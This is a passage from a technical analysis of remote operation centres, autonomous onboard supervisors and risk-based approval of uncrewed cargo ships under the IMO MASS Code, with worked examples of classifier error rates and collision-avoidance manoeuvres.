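A smaller study, *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks*, had six participants monitor simulated uncrewed cargo ships using a remote supervision system built on top of a full ship's bridge system. The researchers concluded that human-factor problems could remain even when designers assemble a system from components they assume to be reliable. The main problems included the limits of the operators' perception. Six people are too few to estimate an error rate, but the result is a reason not to approve a ROC based only on its equipment list.

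A supervisor must also judge manoeuvres that the software has already begun. The University of York's *Boundaries Of AUTonomy (BOAUT)* project studied how operators ashore can detect and diagnose hazardous deviations in time to mitigate them. More broadly, it examined whether support from a monitoring centre makes it possible to assure that autonomous ships are as safe as crewed ones.

Operators can detect a deviation fairly easily because the ship leaves its planned route, but diagnosing it is harder because an autonomous ship is also meant to leave its route when it detects a hazard. If the ship turns left in the crossing example, it may have correctly identified a yacht or mistaken a motorboat for one, and the track on the operator's screen is the same in both cases. So a ROC adds safety only if its operators can detect the deviation, work out the reason for it and still have time to act.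 An owner who shows only that the operators receive live video and can steer the ship has not shown that they can diagnose a deviation.

One remedy is to show operators what the software has detected, how it has classified each object and what it expects to happen next. *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance* (Madsen, 2024), a set of slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, reports that these layers of information improved performance and that the system's projection of what comes next was the most important layer. Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend displays that trace the software's decision back to the COLREG rule it applied. For example, an operator can immediately see the mistake if the display reads "giving way to sailing vessel" next to a picture of a motorboat.

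Showing the system's label first risks biasing the operator, who may well see a sail in five blurred pixels after reading "sailing vessel". For doubtful objects, it might be better to show the picture first and the label only after the operator has answered. This would take a few seconds longer, but the operator's judgement would be independent of the system's.

An assessor still needs to know how often remote operators identify vessels correctly from a ship's video, and how long they take. *A Systematic Analysis of Measurement Methods for Human Factors in Remote Shipping* (2026) treats remote operators' situational awareness, compared with that of navigators on board, as a key factor in safety, and calls for robust, standardised tests. A good test of remote lookout would use the same encounters as the tests of software and officers described earlier. Operators would see them through the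 ship's own cameras and link, without warning, in the middle of a normal watch.

### One operator, several ships

Staffing one post around the clock, 168 hours a week, takes between four and five people working 35 to 40 hours each, before any leave. A conventional ship often covers its bridge watches with three officers. An owner who needs a dedicated operator for each ship therefore saves little on watchkeepers, so the commercial case for a ROC tends to rest on each operator looking after several ships. Porathe, in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, considers this the likely arrangement for long ocean crossings.

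Ships can share an operator as long as they need help at different times. Suppose each ship needs the operator's full attention for 3 minutes an hour, or 5% of the time. When one ship in a group of three calls, the chance that at least one of the others is already using the operator is $1 - 0.95^2$, or about 10%. In a group of ten, it is $1 - 0.95^9$, or 37%. A 3-minute wait uses up most of the 4 minutes available at 1 nautical mile.

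The real figure could be worse because the calculation treats the calls as independent. Ships on the same coast meet the same fog and the same regatta, and ships with the same software are likely to have trouble classifying the same objects. A rule such as "one operator to three ships" is therefore too crude. One operator might manage six ships in mid-ocean but struggle with two ships approaching the same port.

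The Code sets no fixed ratio of operators to ships. Each ship in a shared ROC should have its own safe manning document, and every Administration that has issued one should approve the ROC's overall watchkeeping plan. If an Administration approved a ROC to control one ship and the owner adds a second, the assumptions behind that approval may need another review. These provisions let an Administration set the ratio by route and season, although two Administrations with ships controlled from the same ROC might want different ratios.

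The Code deals with alerts mainly by letting operators delegate them. A console that shows alerts from several ships should group them by ship and let the operator pass the alerts for chosen ships to another console. In an emergency, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over. The owner therefore needs spare operators as well as spare consoles, because a ROC with nobody in reserve can delegate only by overloading someone else.

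### Poor pictures and lost links

A remote operator sees only what the cameras record and the link delivers. One stream of compressed high-definition video takes very roughly 5 megabits per second, so six cameras covering the whole horizon would take about 30. When the link can't carry that much, the system has to lower the resolution or the frame rate. Compression also tends to remove fine detail, including the detail of a distant yacht. The operator may then be unable to see the cone in the yacht's rigging.

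Under the Code, the ship should rank its data in advance so that the most important data gets through when capacity falls. For the lookout, it makes sense to rank a sharp cut-out of each doubtful object above the general view. An uncompressed cut-out of 200 by 200 pixels is about 120 kilobytes and takes about a second to send at 1 megabit per second. The operator should still get some of the wider view, because the cut-outs show only objects that the software has already found.

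Delay is a smaller problem in open water. At 15 knots a ship moves about 4 metres in half a second and 40 metres in 5 seconds, and neither distance matters much when the other vessel is a nautical mile away. A few seconds matter more in a harbour, or when an operator is aiming a zoom camera on a rolling ship. A frozen picture can be worse than none, because the operator may believe that another vessel has stopped. Under the Code, operators should know the state of the link at all times. A running clock on every image would be a simple way to show it.

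If the link fails completely, the ship has to rely on its software alone. Owners can fit two independent links, such as a satellite link and a mobile network near the coast. This protects well against a broken antenna but less well against bad weather, which can weaken both links while rain on the lens makes the classifier worse. Liang and colleagues' scores for detecting ships were lowest in rain. The operator would then be hardest to reach when help is most needed, and a safety case that multiplies a small chance of link failure by a small chance of misclassification would underestimate the risk. The Code's chapter on risk assessment covers this in general terms by calling for precautions that take account of foreseeable events affecting more than one system at once.

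The fallback state also needs to suit the encounter, because a ship that stops whenever it loses its link might stop halfway across a trawler's bow. It is more reliable to keep a ship that depends on its operator out of crowded waters with a weak signal. An Administration could do this through the ship's operational envelope, which should specify where the ship can operate, including the communications coverage it needs and the traffic it can handle.

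### Boredom, fatigue and fading skill

Remote operators spend most of their time watching a ship that is operating normally. Wróbel and colleagues describe it as widely accepted that people supervise highly automated systems poorly, because their minds wander when a task does not require constant interaction. Accident investigators have found the same weakness on the bridges of conventional ships, and moving the watchkeeper to an office does not remove it.

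In an experiment by Veitch and colleagues, participants who monitored for 30 minutes rather than 5 were affected by boredom, but this had only minor effects on their performance. The finding offers limited reassurance, because half an hour is an eighth of a four-hour watch and people who take part in an experiment usually expect something to happen. It cannot be extended to the fourth hour of a night watch in the third uneventful week.

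A ROC does have some advantages here, since its operators don't have to sleep on a rolling ship and a colleague can relieve them in the middle of a watch. The Code also calls for manning levels that account for fatigue and provide enough hours of rest. Zhang and colleagues propose a system that estimates the operator's state in real time and adjusts how much it explains. It might detect that an operator has stopped paying attention, but somebody would have to measure its errors too.

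Giving operators something useful to do may work better than monitoring them. During the watch, they could identify a sample of vessels, including some that the software classified with high confidence. This would keep them looking at real traffic, and each disagreement between operator and software would be evidence of the confident mistakes that on-call operation never reveals. The sample would have to be small enough not to delay the response to an urgent call.

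Operators lose skill more slowly than attention, but skill is harder to restore. Porathe expects that once automation matures, operators will seldom need to intervene and will lose their skills and their "ship sense", the feel for how a ship behaves. They would then be least practised in the rare cases that matter most. Zhang and colleagues find that operators' unsafe actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies.

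Regular simulator practice is the obvious remedy, and the Code extends training and drills to the ROC. But the Code also allows an Administration to accept experience of remote operation in place of sea service when an officer renews a certificate. An operator could in principle stay qualified for years while rarely steering a ship or identifying a doubtful vessel. An Administration would be sensible to accept such experience only with evidence of recent practice, such as a minimum number of takeovers and identifications each year, in simulators if necessary.

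It is also unclear exactly what operators need to learn. The European Maritime Safety Agency commissioned *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres* (Jung, Harre and colleagues, 2023) to answer this question. Man and Persson, who study remote operation of electric ferries, describe a shift from controlling a ship directly to supervising automation. STCW qualifications mostly prepare people for direct control. An officer who can identify a trawler through binoculars still has to learn what the same trawler looks like on compressed video, and when to distrust a label that is usually right.

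### What the master ashore answers for

Only one master should be responsible for a MASS at any moment, though several may take turns during a voyage. A master taking over should have enough time to understand the situation before accepting responsibility. The Code's chapter on manning doesn't limit how many ships one master may be responsible for at once. A master ashore could therefore have to make decisions for two ships in the same minute, which a master on board never has to do.

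According to *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), a responsibility appropriate to someone's role should be clear, suit the context, be achievable in practice with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. The paper calls it unrealistic to expect a person to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly, and applies its framework to a fictitious fatal collision between a crewless vessel and a crewed one.

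A master who is called at half a nautical mile, or never called because the software's confidence is high, is responsible for the ship under the Code but could not have done what that responsibility requires. In both cases, the people who could have prevented the collision are probably those who chose the cameras, set the threshold for calling, or decided how many ships one operator should watch. Porter and colleagues hold that software can have tasks but no legal or moral duties. Companies can have such duties, so an investigator can consider their responsibility as well as the master's.

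One objection to spreading responsibility is that nobody then feels responsible, a problem seafaring has long avoided by putting one person in charge. This is a good reason to keep a single master with authority over the ship, but it doesn't justify treating the master as the only safeguard or excusing an owner who gave the master too little time.

Courts may take a while to settle questions of liability. The University of York's *Remote control centres in autonomous shipping (Swansea University)* describes a project that began before the Code existed and found that the rules made little provision for people permanently ashore and left both criminal and civil liability unclear. The Code now provides for a master ashore, but as non-mandatory guidance it cannot settle who must pay or who has committed an offence. An Administration can prevent some of these cases by asking the owner for a time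 budget like the one above, with figures measured at the actual ROC, and refusing any arrangement in which the master would learn of a doubtful vessel too late to avoid it.

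## Relying on an autonomous supervisor

The other interim proposal is an autonomous supervisor, which is onboard software that monitors the ship's other automatic systems and acts, or calls a human, when they cannot handle a situation. It needs no communications link, is not affected by boredom, and can respond in seconds, while a remote operator may need minutes to take over. Its weakness is that it usually uses the same images as the classifier it checks.

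### Software in the officers' roles

In 2021 Kjeld Dittmann, Mogens Blanke and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU) and the University of Southern Denmark published a design with three supervisors. They likened the coordination supervisor to a captain, the navigation supervisor to a navigator, and the platform supervisor to a chief engineer. They mapped officers' duties under STCW to software modules and left what the software could not handle to a human ashore.

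*Risk mitigation by design of autonomous maritime automation systems* (Dittmann and Blanke, 2022) develops the design for GreenHopper, a small harbour ferry. It uses STCW's distinction between the operational level, which covers standing a watch, and the management level, which covers a master's duties. Software that replaces the officer of the watch needs only the operational skills, and people in a ROC can cover the rest.

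Keeping a navigational watch is an operational duty. GreenHopper has daylight and infrared cameras, two kinds of radar, and lidar. Its software compares their detections with the chart, satellite positioning and AIS. The navigation supervisor identifies other ships and sends the ROC their expected course and speed, along with any risks. If the ferry has to avoid something, a planner changes the route and a separate control system steers along it. Enevoldsen, Blanke and Galeazzi (2023) describe the planner, which is designed to avoid both collisions and groundings, in *Autonomy for Ferries and Harbour Buses*. While the bridge is unattended, the people ashore serve as officer of the watch, even though lookout and steering are automated.

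Answering a distress signal is also on STCW's list for watchkeeping officers, but the 2021 design passes this task to a human. This makes sense, because rescues are rare and varied, and the master has the legal duty to help. But the software must recognise the signal before passing it on. A radio distress alert is easy to recognise because it arrives in a form that a computer can read, but someone waving both arms in a dinghy is much harder to recognise.

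An Administration can use such a mapping to check that every duty on the STCW list is assigned to a module or a person, since a forgotten duty is easy to miss in a large software project. But the mapping does not show how well the module or person performs the duty. An officer has to pass examinations before keeping a watch, and a module assigned the watch still needs to be tested. The 2021 paper presents a design and a mapping but no measured safety result.

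According to DTU's *Autonomous technology* (2022), the Tuco shipyard in Faaborg built the ferry, and the university developed its autonomous technology with industry partners. Dittmann and Blanke planned trials for August 2022, followed by service with a person still on board. *GreenHopper* (2024) reports that the ferry was commissioned in December 2022, and discusses lessons learned and continuing validation. Marx writes in *Automatic, cooperative maneuvering of watercraft within ports* that the initiative aims to demonstrate decision support for experiments with temporarily unattended navigation. The crossing is 700 metres and takes about three minutes at the ferry's top speed of 8 knots.

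DTU describes a catamaran for up to 24 passengers. It weighs 15 tonnes and has two thrusters that can turn, so it can stop or hold its position much more easily than a cargo ship. Even a perfect record on this route would be weak evidence of how safely a cargo ship would operate among yachts and trawlers.

### What a supervisor can detect

The easiest warning sign to detect is a low confidence score. In the earlier example, the software gave a craft a 71% probability of being a motorboat and 26% of being a sailing vessel. A supervisor can reject the label and have the ship treat the craft as unidentified. It doesn't need a second classification to do this, but the method works only if the scores are well calibrated.

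Comparing sensors is better for catching missed objects than wrong labels. If radar detects an echo where the camera software shows open water, the supervisor can slow the ship or point a zoom camera at the echo. If both detect a small craft, radar can confirm its position but not whether it is under sail. AIS can contradict the camera's label, but only when the other vessel transmits.

A supervisor can also compare a vessel's movement with the tracker's prediction. Let $d$ be the distance between the predicted and measured positions, and $s$ the usual error in each direction. If the errors follow a normal curve, the probability of a gap at least as large as $d$ is

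$$P = \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

If the usual error is 30 metres, a gap of 90 metres has a probability of about 1%. A radar that measures every 2.5 seconds would produce one such gap by chance about every four minutes for each vessel, so the supervisor should wait for several in a row before reacting.

This check detects a boat that suddenly turns, but it fails in the crossing example, where a yacht mislabelled as a motorboat holds its course and speed as the tracker predicts. To find the mistake, the supervisor has to detect that the craft has not given way, although a motorboat there should. That evidence comes late, because a motorboat's skipper may also wait a few minutes before turning.

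The ship can sometimes settle the question sooner by checking the wind. A yacht cannot sail within roughly 40 degrees of the direction the wind is coming from. If the wind is from the east, a craft moving steadily east at 5 knots is almost certainly using its engine, unless a strong current is carrying it. This check needs only radar and a wind gauge. It could correct a motorboat mislabelled as a yacht, but not the more dangerous opposite error, since a motorboat can travel in any direction.

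### When the supervisor repeats the mistake

On a crewed ship, the captain can look out of the window and disagree with the navigator. An autonomous supervisor that reads only the software navigator's list of objects cannot check that list independently. If the sensor fusion, which combines the sensor readings into one picture, wrongly outputs "motorboat, 98%", the supervisor will still apply the rules for a motorboat and stand on. The operator ashore may receive the same label, because in Dittmann and Blanke's design the navigation supervisor provides the ROC's information about other ships.

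Dittmann and Blanke's software can isolate modules that behave abnormally, which limits the damage from software defects, failed components and cyberattacks. When the classification module gives an object the wrong label with high confidence, the supervisor has no such fault to isolate, because the module has run on time and its output is in the right format.

When one cause defeats both the classifier and its supervisor, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Suppose a supervisor corrects 90% of the classifier errors whose cause does not affect it, and none of the others. If half of all errors have a cause that affects both, the supervisor corrects only 45% of the total. Adding a second supervisor of the same kind would hardly help, because it would fail on the same half.

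Separate computers and power supplies protect against breakdowns, but do nothing about a white sail against a white sky. For that, the supervisor needs its own source of evidence:

- A camera in another position, with its own lens, helps with salt, glare and spray, but not with fog or distance.
- A network from another developer, trained on other images, helps with gaps in the training data. But two developers may both have too few pictures of trawlers with their gear out.
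- Checks based on wind, movement or AIS use different information altogether. They apply only to some vessels and some situations.

An assessor should measure whether the supervisor fails independently of the classifier, rather than infer it from a system diagram. To do this, the assessor takes the encounters in which the classifier was confidently wrong and counts how often the supervisor was also wrong. If the supervisor fails in 10% of all encounters but in 60% of these, their failures are far from independent. The test needs a lot of data, because a classifier that is confidently wrong in 2% of encounters produces only 20 useful cases in 1,000.

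Chapter 7 of the IMO's Code calls for protective measures that consist mainly of independent layers, with more layers where the risk is greater. The chapters on particular systems vary in how much independence they call for. The system that monitors stability should be open to continuous supervision by an independent function or a human, and the means of detecting a fire should be independent of the means of confirming it. In the navigation chapter, only the override has to be independent. An Administration that wants an independent check on the lookout can base it on chapter 7, but will itself have to specify the check.

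### Doubtful labels and unfamiliar objects

Software can also output a short list of possible labels instead of rejecting a doubtful one. In conformal prediction, the developer runs the classifier on labelled test images and finds the score that the correct label exceeds in 95% of them. At sea, the software lists every label that scores above this cut-off. If the cut-off is 20%, the craft in the example gets both "motorboat" and "sailing vessel", and the ship can plan for either.

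The list should contain the true type about 95% of the time if encounters at sea resemble the test images. But this is an average over all craft, so if one craft in 20 is a yacht under sail, the software could leave "sailing vessel" off the list for every one of them and still reach 95%. Setting a separate cut-off for each type fixes this, but it requires enough labelled images of each type, which are scarce for the vessels in Rule 18.

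A drifting container needs another approach because none of the labels fits it. A run-time monitor, which checks the software while the ship is operating, can compare the whole scene with earlier ones. One kind uses a network that converts each image into a list of numbers, so that similar scenes get similar lists. If the current list is far from all those recorded in normal operation, the monitor raises an alert, even if the object can't be identified. This is less useful when a yacht is mistaken for a motorboat, because both appear in normal operation.

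*Foundation models on the bridge* combines a fast monitor of this kind with the slower vision-language model described earlier. After an alert, the model gets one camera image with up to 15 numbered paths over open water and chooses a path or holds position. If the model fails to answer, gives an invalid answer or has no safe path to choose from, the vessel holds position. An operator can override the model at any time.

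The researchers tested the choices on 40 harbour scenes, ten each with diving flags, people in the water, fires and warning signs. They used AI image editing to add the fires and signs. The model's choices matched people's judgements more closely than simple geometric rules did. Models that answered in under ten seconds did nearly as well at scene understanding as slower ones. A ship at 12 knots covers only about 60 metres in ten seconds.

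This is a promising way to handle unfamiliar situations, but it is far from a safety case. A system that fails one time in four could still get a perfect score on ten scenes of one kind. The researchers do not claim that the monitor will detect every anomaly, and the model is queried only if the monitor raises an alert. They knew of no earlier work on anomalies in images from a vessel's own cameras, so an Administration has few results to compare with theirs.

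### Acting without knowing the type

A supervisor that cannot identify a vessel may still be able to keep clear of it. But ships have no default response to doubt that is as safe as braking usually is on a railway, because the result depends on what the other vessel does at the same time. The table uses the earlier crossing example, in which the ship is heading north at 12 knots and the craft east at 5 knots, with about 10 minutes until they nearly collide. In the table, speed changes and the craft's turn are instant, except that the ship takes 10 minutes and 1 nautical mile to stop.

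| Ship's response | Craft holds its course and speed | Craft turns right and heads south | Craft halves its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds its course and speed | Under 60 metres | 0.8 nautical miles | 0.4 nautical miles |
| Halves its speed | 0.7 nautical miles | 0.8 nautical miles | Under 60 metres |
| Stops | 1.0 nautical mile | 0.8 nautical miles | 1.0 nautical mile |

Halving the ship's speed works well if the other craft holds its course, as a yacht would. But if the craft is a motorboat whose skipper also slows down to let the ship pass, the two stay on a collision course and take twice as long to meet. The supervisor should therefore keep watching the craft after ordering the ship to slow, and use the extra 10 minutes to respond if the craft slows too.

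Stopping looks best in the table, but the table contains only two vessels. A ship that stops in a busy channel may force the ships behind it to turn, and wind or current can push it towards the shore. Under COLREG, a stopped ship is still under way unless it is at anchor, aground or tied up, so it must still keep clear of a yacht under sail. It also cannot show the two red lights of a vessel not under command, because uncertainty about a label doesn't disable its engine or rudder.

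If the craft is a motorboat, slowing or stopping also breaches the ship's duty to stand on. The supervisor can often avoid this conflict by acting before any risk of collision exists. If radar picks up the craft at just over 4 nautical miles, 20 minutes before a collision would occur, turning right by only 10 degrees keeps the vessels at least about 0.7 nautical miles apart. COLREG does not specify when risk of collision begins, so an assessor could dispute whether 20 minutes is early enough. Radar may also fail to pick up a small yacht at that distance, and the other skipper could easily miss such a slight turn.

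Late in an encounter, the other craft's classification stops mattering. Under Rule 17, once the vessels are so close that the give-way vessel cannot avoid a collision by its action alone, the stand-on vessel must act too. A supervisor could calculate this moment from the range and speed of both vessels and the ship's turning ability, then order whatever manoeuvre leaves the most room. This check needs a good track of the other craft but not its type, so it still works when the classifier is confidently wrong. But it is a last resort, and an attentive officer would usually have acted much earlier.

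### Fallback states

Under the Code, a fallback state is a predefined state that a MASS enters when it can no longer stay within its operational envelope. Depending on the route, it might mean slowing down, holding position, leaving the traffic lane or anchoring. The designer has to define what triggers the state, what the ship does and how it recovers, and the Administration should be able to test all of this. If the risk assessment shows a need, the ship should have more than one independent fallback state available at any time during normal operation.

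Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, point out that a fallback state only has to avoid intolerable risk and is not generally the state with the lowest risk. For example, anchoring may be tolerable even though continuing slowly to a sheltered bay would be safer. They also treat a planned handover to an operator as part of normal operation rather than as a fallback.

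The supervisor may not recognise that the ship needs a fallback state. Each system should be able to detect whether it is still within the conditions it was designed for. A classifier can measure darkness or heavy rain to check this. If the classifier is outside those conditions but the ship as a whole can continue safely, the Code treats the result as a degraded state, and no fallback is necessary. Mislabelling a yacht on a clear afternoon does not trigger even a degraded state, because the weather is within limits and every sensor is working. The ship therefore continues in what appears to be normal operation.

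A designer can partly close this gap by making "unidentified vessel on a collision course" a separate trigger for a fallback state. The record that accompanies the ship's safety certificate includes a table of fallback states, with their entry conditions and responses. An Administration could require the table to include this trigger, with a time limit such as 8 minutes before the closest approach. The limit must leave enough time for the response to work. The trigger would still not cover vessels that the software has confidently misidentified.

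The response also has to suit the ship. The small research vessel in *Foundation models on the bridge* started from rest, moved at 1 knot and could hold its position with thrusters. A cargo ship with one propeller and a rudder cannot hold its position in a crosswind, and it steers worse as it slows down. The researchers note that stopping to wait for a human is not always possible and can increase the risk.

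### The supervisor's place in the Code

The Code defines an "agent" as a human or software "responsible for performing or supervising control actions", so an owner can name an autonomous supervisor in the ship's documents as the agent that supervises the lookout. But the ship must still have a human master, and its remote operators must still be ready to take over, so the owner cannot use the supervisor to justify leaving the ship without human oversight.

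The Danish design fits this arrangement because it calls for human help when the software cannot handle a situation. The call has to come early enough. Rødseth and Wennersberg express this as a condition:

$$T_{DL} > T_{MR}$$

Here $T_{DL}$ is how far ahead the automation can reliably predict that it will not need the operator, and $T_{MR}$ is the maximum time the operator needs to understand the situation and take control safely. If everyone is asleep on an ocean crossing and $T_{MR}$ is 20 minutes, the automation must be able to predict reliably that it will not need the operator for the next 20 minutes. They think this may be feasible on the open sea in fair weather with a good long-range radar.

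The condition is hard to meet for a lookout near the coast. Software can predict from a radar track where a craft will be in 10 minutes, but not whether the camera will have identified it by then. If the supervisor calls the operator about every craft it cannot confidently identify, it will make the many needless calls described in the previous chapter. If it waits for a better picture, the operator may have too little time to respond.

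Cautious manoeuvres are most useful here because a supervisor that slows the ship or turns early, and alerts the operator at the same moment, can lengthen the time available to respond. The supervisor should also report what it has done and why, because an operator who finds the ship already turning might otherwise reverse the manoeuvre.

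## Assessing whether a whole ship is safe enough to approve

An Administration approves a whole ship, so it may still approve one with a weak classifier if the ship seldom depends on the classifier or if something else reliably corrects its mistakes. Chapter 6 of the MASS Code has a five-step process for assessing whether a ship is safe enough to approve. The applicant submits documents at each step, and the steps may overlap.

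| Step | Main documents | What to ask about the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design development | Concept of operations, first risk assessment, approval basis | Does the applicant treat identifying vessel types as critical to safety? |
| Preliminary design approval | Full risk assessment, allocation of tasks, list of deviations from the rules, test plan | Who or what corrects a wrong label, and will the tests measure how often? |
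| Testing | Test and simulation reports | What is the error rate for each vessel type? |
| Final approval | Final design, summary of why the ship is equivalent | Do the ship's limits match the test results? |
| Operation | Revised documents after any change | Does new software perform as well as the version in the tests? |

The approval basis lists the requirements the ship must be shown to meet. IMO expects this list to change considerably during the approval process. That flexibility suits a new kind of ship, but it also means a requirement could be relaxed after the classifier has failed it. An Administration can prevent this by agreeing a maximum error rate for each vessel type before testing starts.

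### Restricting the route, the hours and the speed

The concept of operations describes the ship, its autonomous and remote functions, and who or what performs and supervises each one. Every later step of the assessment is based on it. It includes the operational envelope, which covers the operating area, traffic, weather and any limits that apply only in certain modes. Each system also has its own limits, which the Code calls its operational design domain. For example, a classifier might be limited to daylight and visibility of at least 3 nautical miles.

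Restrictions are usually the quickest remedy for a weak classifier because they need no new technology. A route away from fishing grounds and yacht harbours reduces the number of encounters in which a vessel's type matters. Sailing only by day avoids night encounters with yachts whose lights are visible at just 1 nautical mile. In the crossing example, if the software identifies the yacht at 1 nautical mile, slowing from 12 knots to 8 increases the time left before a collision from 4.6 minutes to 6.4.

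Limits on season, daylight and area are more dependable than limits on traffic or fog, because the owner knows the date, the time of sunset and the route before departure. A limit on traffic is harder to apply, because a MASS can count only the vessels it detects and may miss small yachts. Traffic and fog can also take a ship outside its envelope mid-passage. It must then enter a fallback state, perhaps among the vessels that caused the problem.

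The envelope can also differ between phases of a voyage. An officer on board could keep the lookout along the coast and hand over to software offshore, where few yachts and fishing boats go. This removes much of the risk from misclassification but also much of the saving, because the officer usually has to stay on board for the whole voyage.

### Rating the risk with RBAT

Chapter 7 does not prescribe a risk assessment method but refers to several, including the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT). The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) had the classification society DNV develop RBAT between 2020 and 2024. EMSA was concerned that flag states would interpret the rules for alternative designs differently and accept different levels of safety.

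Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues (2025), in *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description*, divide the current version into 19 steps in five parts. For the lookout on the cargo ship in the earlier examples, the five parts would go roughly like this:

1. The analysts break the voyage down into phases, operations, functions and single actions, and note who or what performs and supervises each action. One action is identifying a detected vessel on the coastal leg. Software performs it and an on-call operator supervises it.
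2. They work out how the action could go wrong, for example by coming too late, and what could cause this. They also note what else must be present for harm to follow (here, a yacht on a collision course), how often it is present, and the worst outcome if nothing intervenes. For a yacht with two people aboard, the worst outcome is two deaths.
3. They list everything that could still prevent the collision. A measure counts only if it suits the situation, would be working at the time, and is independent of the original cause and of the other measures. If it relies on a person, they check whether the person could realistically do the task.
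4. They rate the risk from the severity, the exposure and the effectiveness of the measures. They also check how the rating changes if one operator supervises two ships that enter the same phase at once.
5. If the rating is too high, they add or improve measures.

RBAT rates risks without estimating how likely the failure is. In EMSA's *Specific MASS Concepts & Risk Evaluation Technique Proposed for Testing the RBAT* (2021), DNV explains that many of the risks on a MASS come from software, and that nobody can predict the probability of software failures with much confidence. The version of RBAT in that report therefore rated each risk by its severity and by the number of effective, independent layers of mitigation. The table shows its ratings for accidents that kill people.

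| Independent layers that can prevent the accident | One death | Several deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | High | High |
| One | High | High |
| Two | Medium | High |
| Three | Medium | Medium |

The owner must reduce a high risk whatever the cost. The owner must also reduce a medium risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), meaning that any further step would cost far more than it was worth. DNV also proposed requiring one fewer layer if the hazard is present less than 10% of the operating time, and two fewer if it is present less than 1%. Keeping the ship away from yachts lowers the number of layers it needs.

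The autonomous supervisor and the on-call operator count as one layer of protection at most, because the operator acts only when the supervisor raises an alert and so can't catch errors the supervisor misses. If the supervisor relies on the classifier's images, even one layer is too generous. DNV's scale requires a layer to be able to prevent the accident whatever caused the failure, and such a supervisor can't do that. An operator who watches the traffic continuously is easier to justify as a separate layer.

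*Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* (Øie, 2020), from an earlier project for EMSA, recommended that the ship enter a predefined safe state if the operator does not respond to a call within a set time. The system that takes it there should be separate from the main navigation system. This protects against an operator who is asleep or overloaded, but not against a mistake the ship's automation makes confidently, because it then does not call the operator.

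Rajabally and Wylie, in *Maritime Autonomy and Safety at Sea*, think RBAT is useful because it can assess risks whose likelihood nobody can reliably estimate. They also point out that equivalence to a human is a more ambiguous test than ALARP, but potentially a less demanding one. The European Commission's *Union submission to the 107th session*, a draft proposal to the IMO for its 2023 meeting, presented RBAT as suitable for assessing equivalence too. RBAT's ratings alone can't show equivalence, because a medium risk on a MASS could be higher or lower than the risk on a conventional ship. Analysts would also have to rate a conventional ship on the same route. A lone officer on the bridge might not have three independent layers either, in which case the matrix would be stricter than equivalence.

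Misclassification also differs from the software faults that led DNV to drop probability, because the classifier is usually working as designed but isn't accurate enough. Rajabally and Wylie describe this kind of hazard, which self-driving car safety engineers call functional insufficiency. A tester can show the software many yachts and count the mistakes, so it makes sense to add error rates to the RBAT analysis for the lookout.

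### Following 1,000 encounters through the ship

The figures in this example are invented. A ship has 1,000 encounters a year in which the other vessel's type determines what the ship must do, and its classifier misidentifies the vessel in 2% of them. The autonomous supervisor flags 90% of these errors, and the remote operator corrects 95% of the flagged ones in time.

| Stage | Errors per year |
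|---|---|
| The classifier gets the type wrong | 20 |
| The supervisor flags the error | 18 |
| The operator corrects it | 17.1 |
| Flagged but not corrected | 0.9 |
| Never flagged | 2 |
| Total left | 2.9 |

About two thirds of the remaining errors never reached the operator, so even a perfect operator would leave 2 a year. On these figures, the supervisor and operator together reduce errors by a factor of about 7. That is less than the maximum factor of 10 that DNV allowed for one protective function not developed to a functional safety standard.

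The operator can also add errors. If the supervisor raises false alarms about 10% of the 980 correct labels, the operator gets 98 needless calls besides the 18 real ones. An operator who wrongly changes 2% of those 98 labels creates about 2 new errors a year, which brings the total to 4.9. Øie lists distrust of automation as a reason operators might override a system that was working properly. An assessor who tests operators only on the classifier's mistakes will not find these added errors.

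Multiplying the percentages gives the right answer only if the testers measured each rate on the cases that reach that stage. They have to measure the 90% on the classifier's errors, and the 95% on the errors the supervisor flagged. Applicants may find it easier to test each part separately, perhaps on clear pictures, but such tests can miss cases like a small yacht against a low sun, which is hard for the classifier, the supervisor and the operator because all three depend on the same image.

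Suppose half of the 20 errors involve poor images, and the rates above hold only for good images. With poor images, the supervisor flags 50% of the errors and the operator corrects 60% of the flagged errors.

| | Good images | Poor images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier gets the type wrong | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| The supervisor flags the error | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| The operator corrects it | 8.55 | 3 | 11.55 |
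| Total left | 1.45 | 7 | 8.45 |

Nearly three times as many errors remain, although the classifier is no worse than before. A perfect operator would now leave 6 errors, and the best remedy also changes.

| Change to the ship | Errors left, independent failures | Errors left, dependent failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 8.5 |
| The operator corrects every flagged error | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| The supervisor flags 95% of errors in good images | 2.0 | 8.0 |
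| The ship has half as many of these encounters | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| The ship avoids conditions that give poor images | 1.5 | 1.5 |

For the independent case, the last two rows assume that half of the errors disappear and that the supervisor and operator perform as before. In the dependent case, keeping the ship in port when the images would be poor helps far more than improving the supervisor or the operator. This requires the owner to predict those conditions, which is easier for darkness than for drizzle.

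Most of the remaining errors would not end in a collision, because the other skipper would act or the ship would turn at the last moment. In the earlier invented accident table, a conventional ship has four collisions with fishing vessels and sailing boats per 1,000 ship-years. A MASS with 2.9 errors a year would make 2,900 errors in that time, so it could match the conventional ship only if no more than one error in 725 led to a collision, even if nothing else caused collisions with these vessels. With 8.45 errors a year, the limit is about one in 2,100.

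Whether 2.9 errors a year is too many depends on how many mistakes an attentive officer would leave uncorrected in the same 1,000 encounters. The ship's lookout is better than the officer's if the officer would leave five, but much worse if the officer would leave only one.

### Preliminary approval and the test plan

By the end of the second step, the applicant has submitted a full risk assessment and a plan for testing the ship. This is the best time to challenge how they treat the classifier, because the plan determines what the tests will measure. If the plan covers only whether the ship detects other vessels, even an excellent final report may contain no error rate for classifying yachts.

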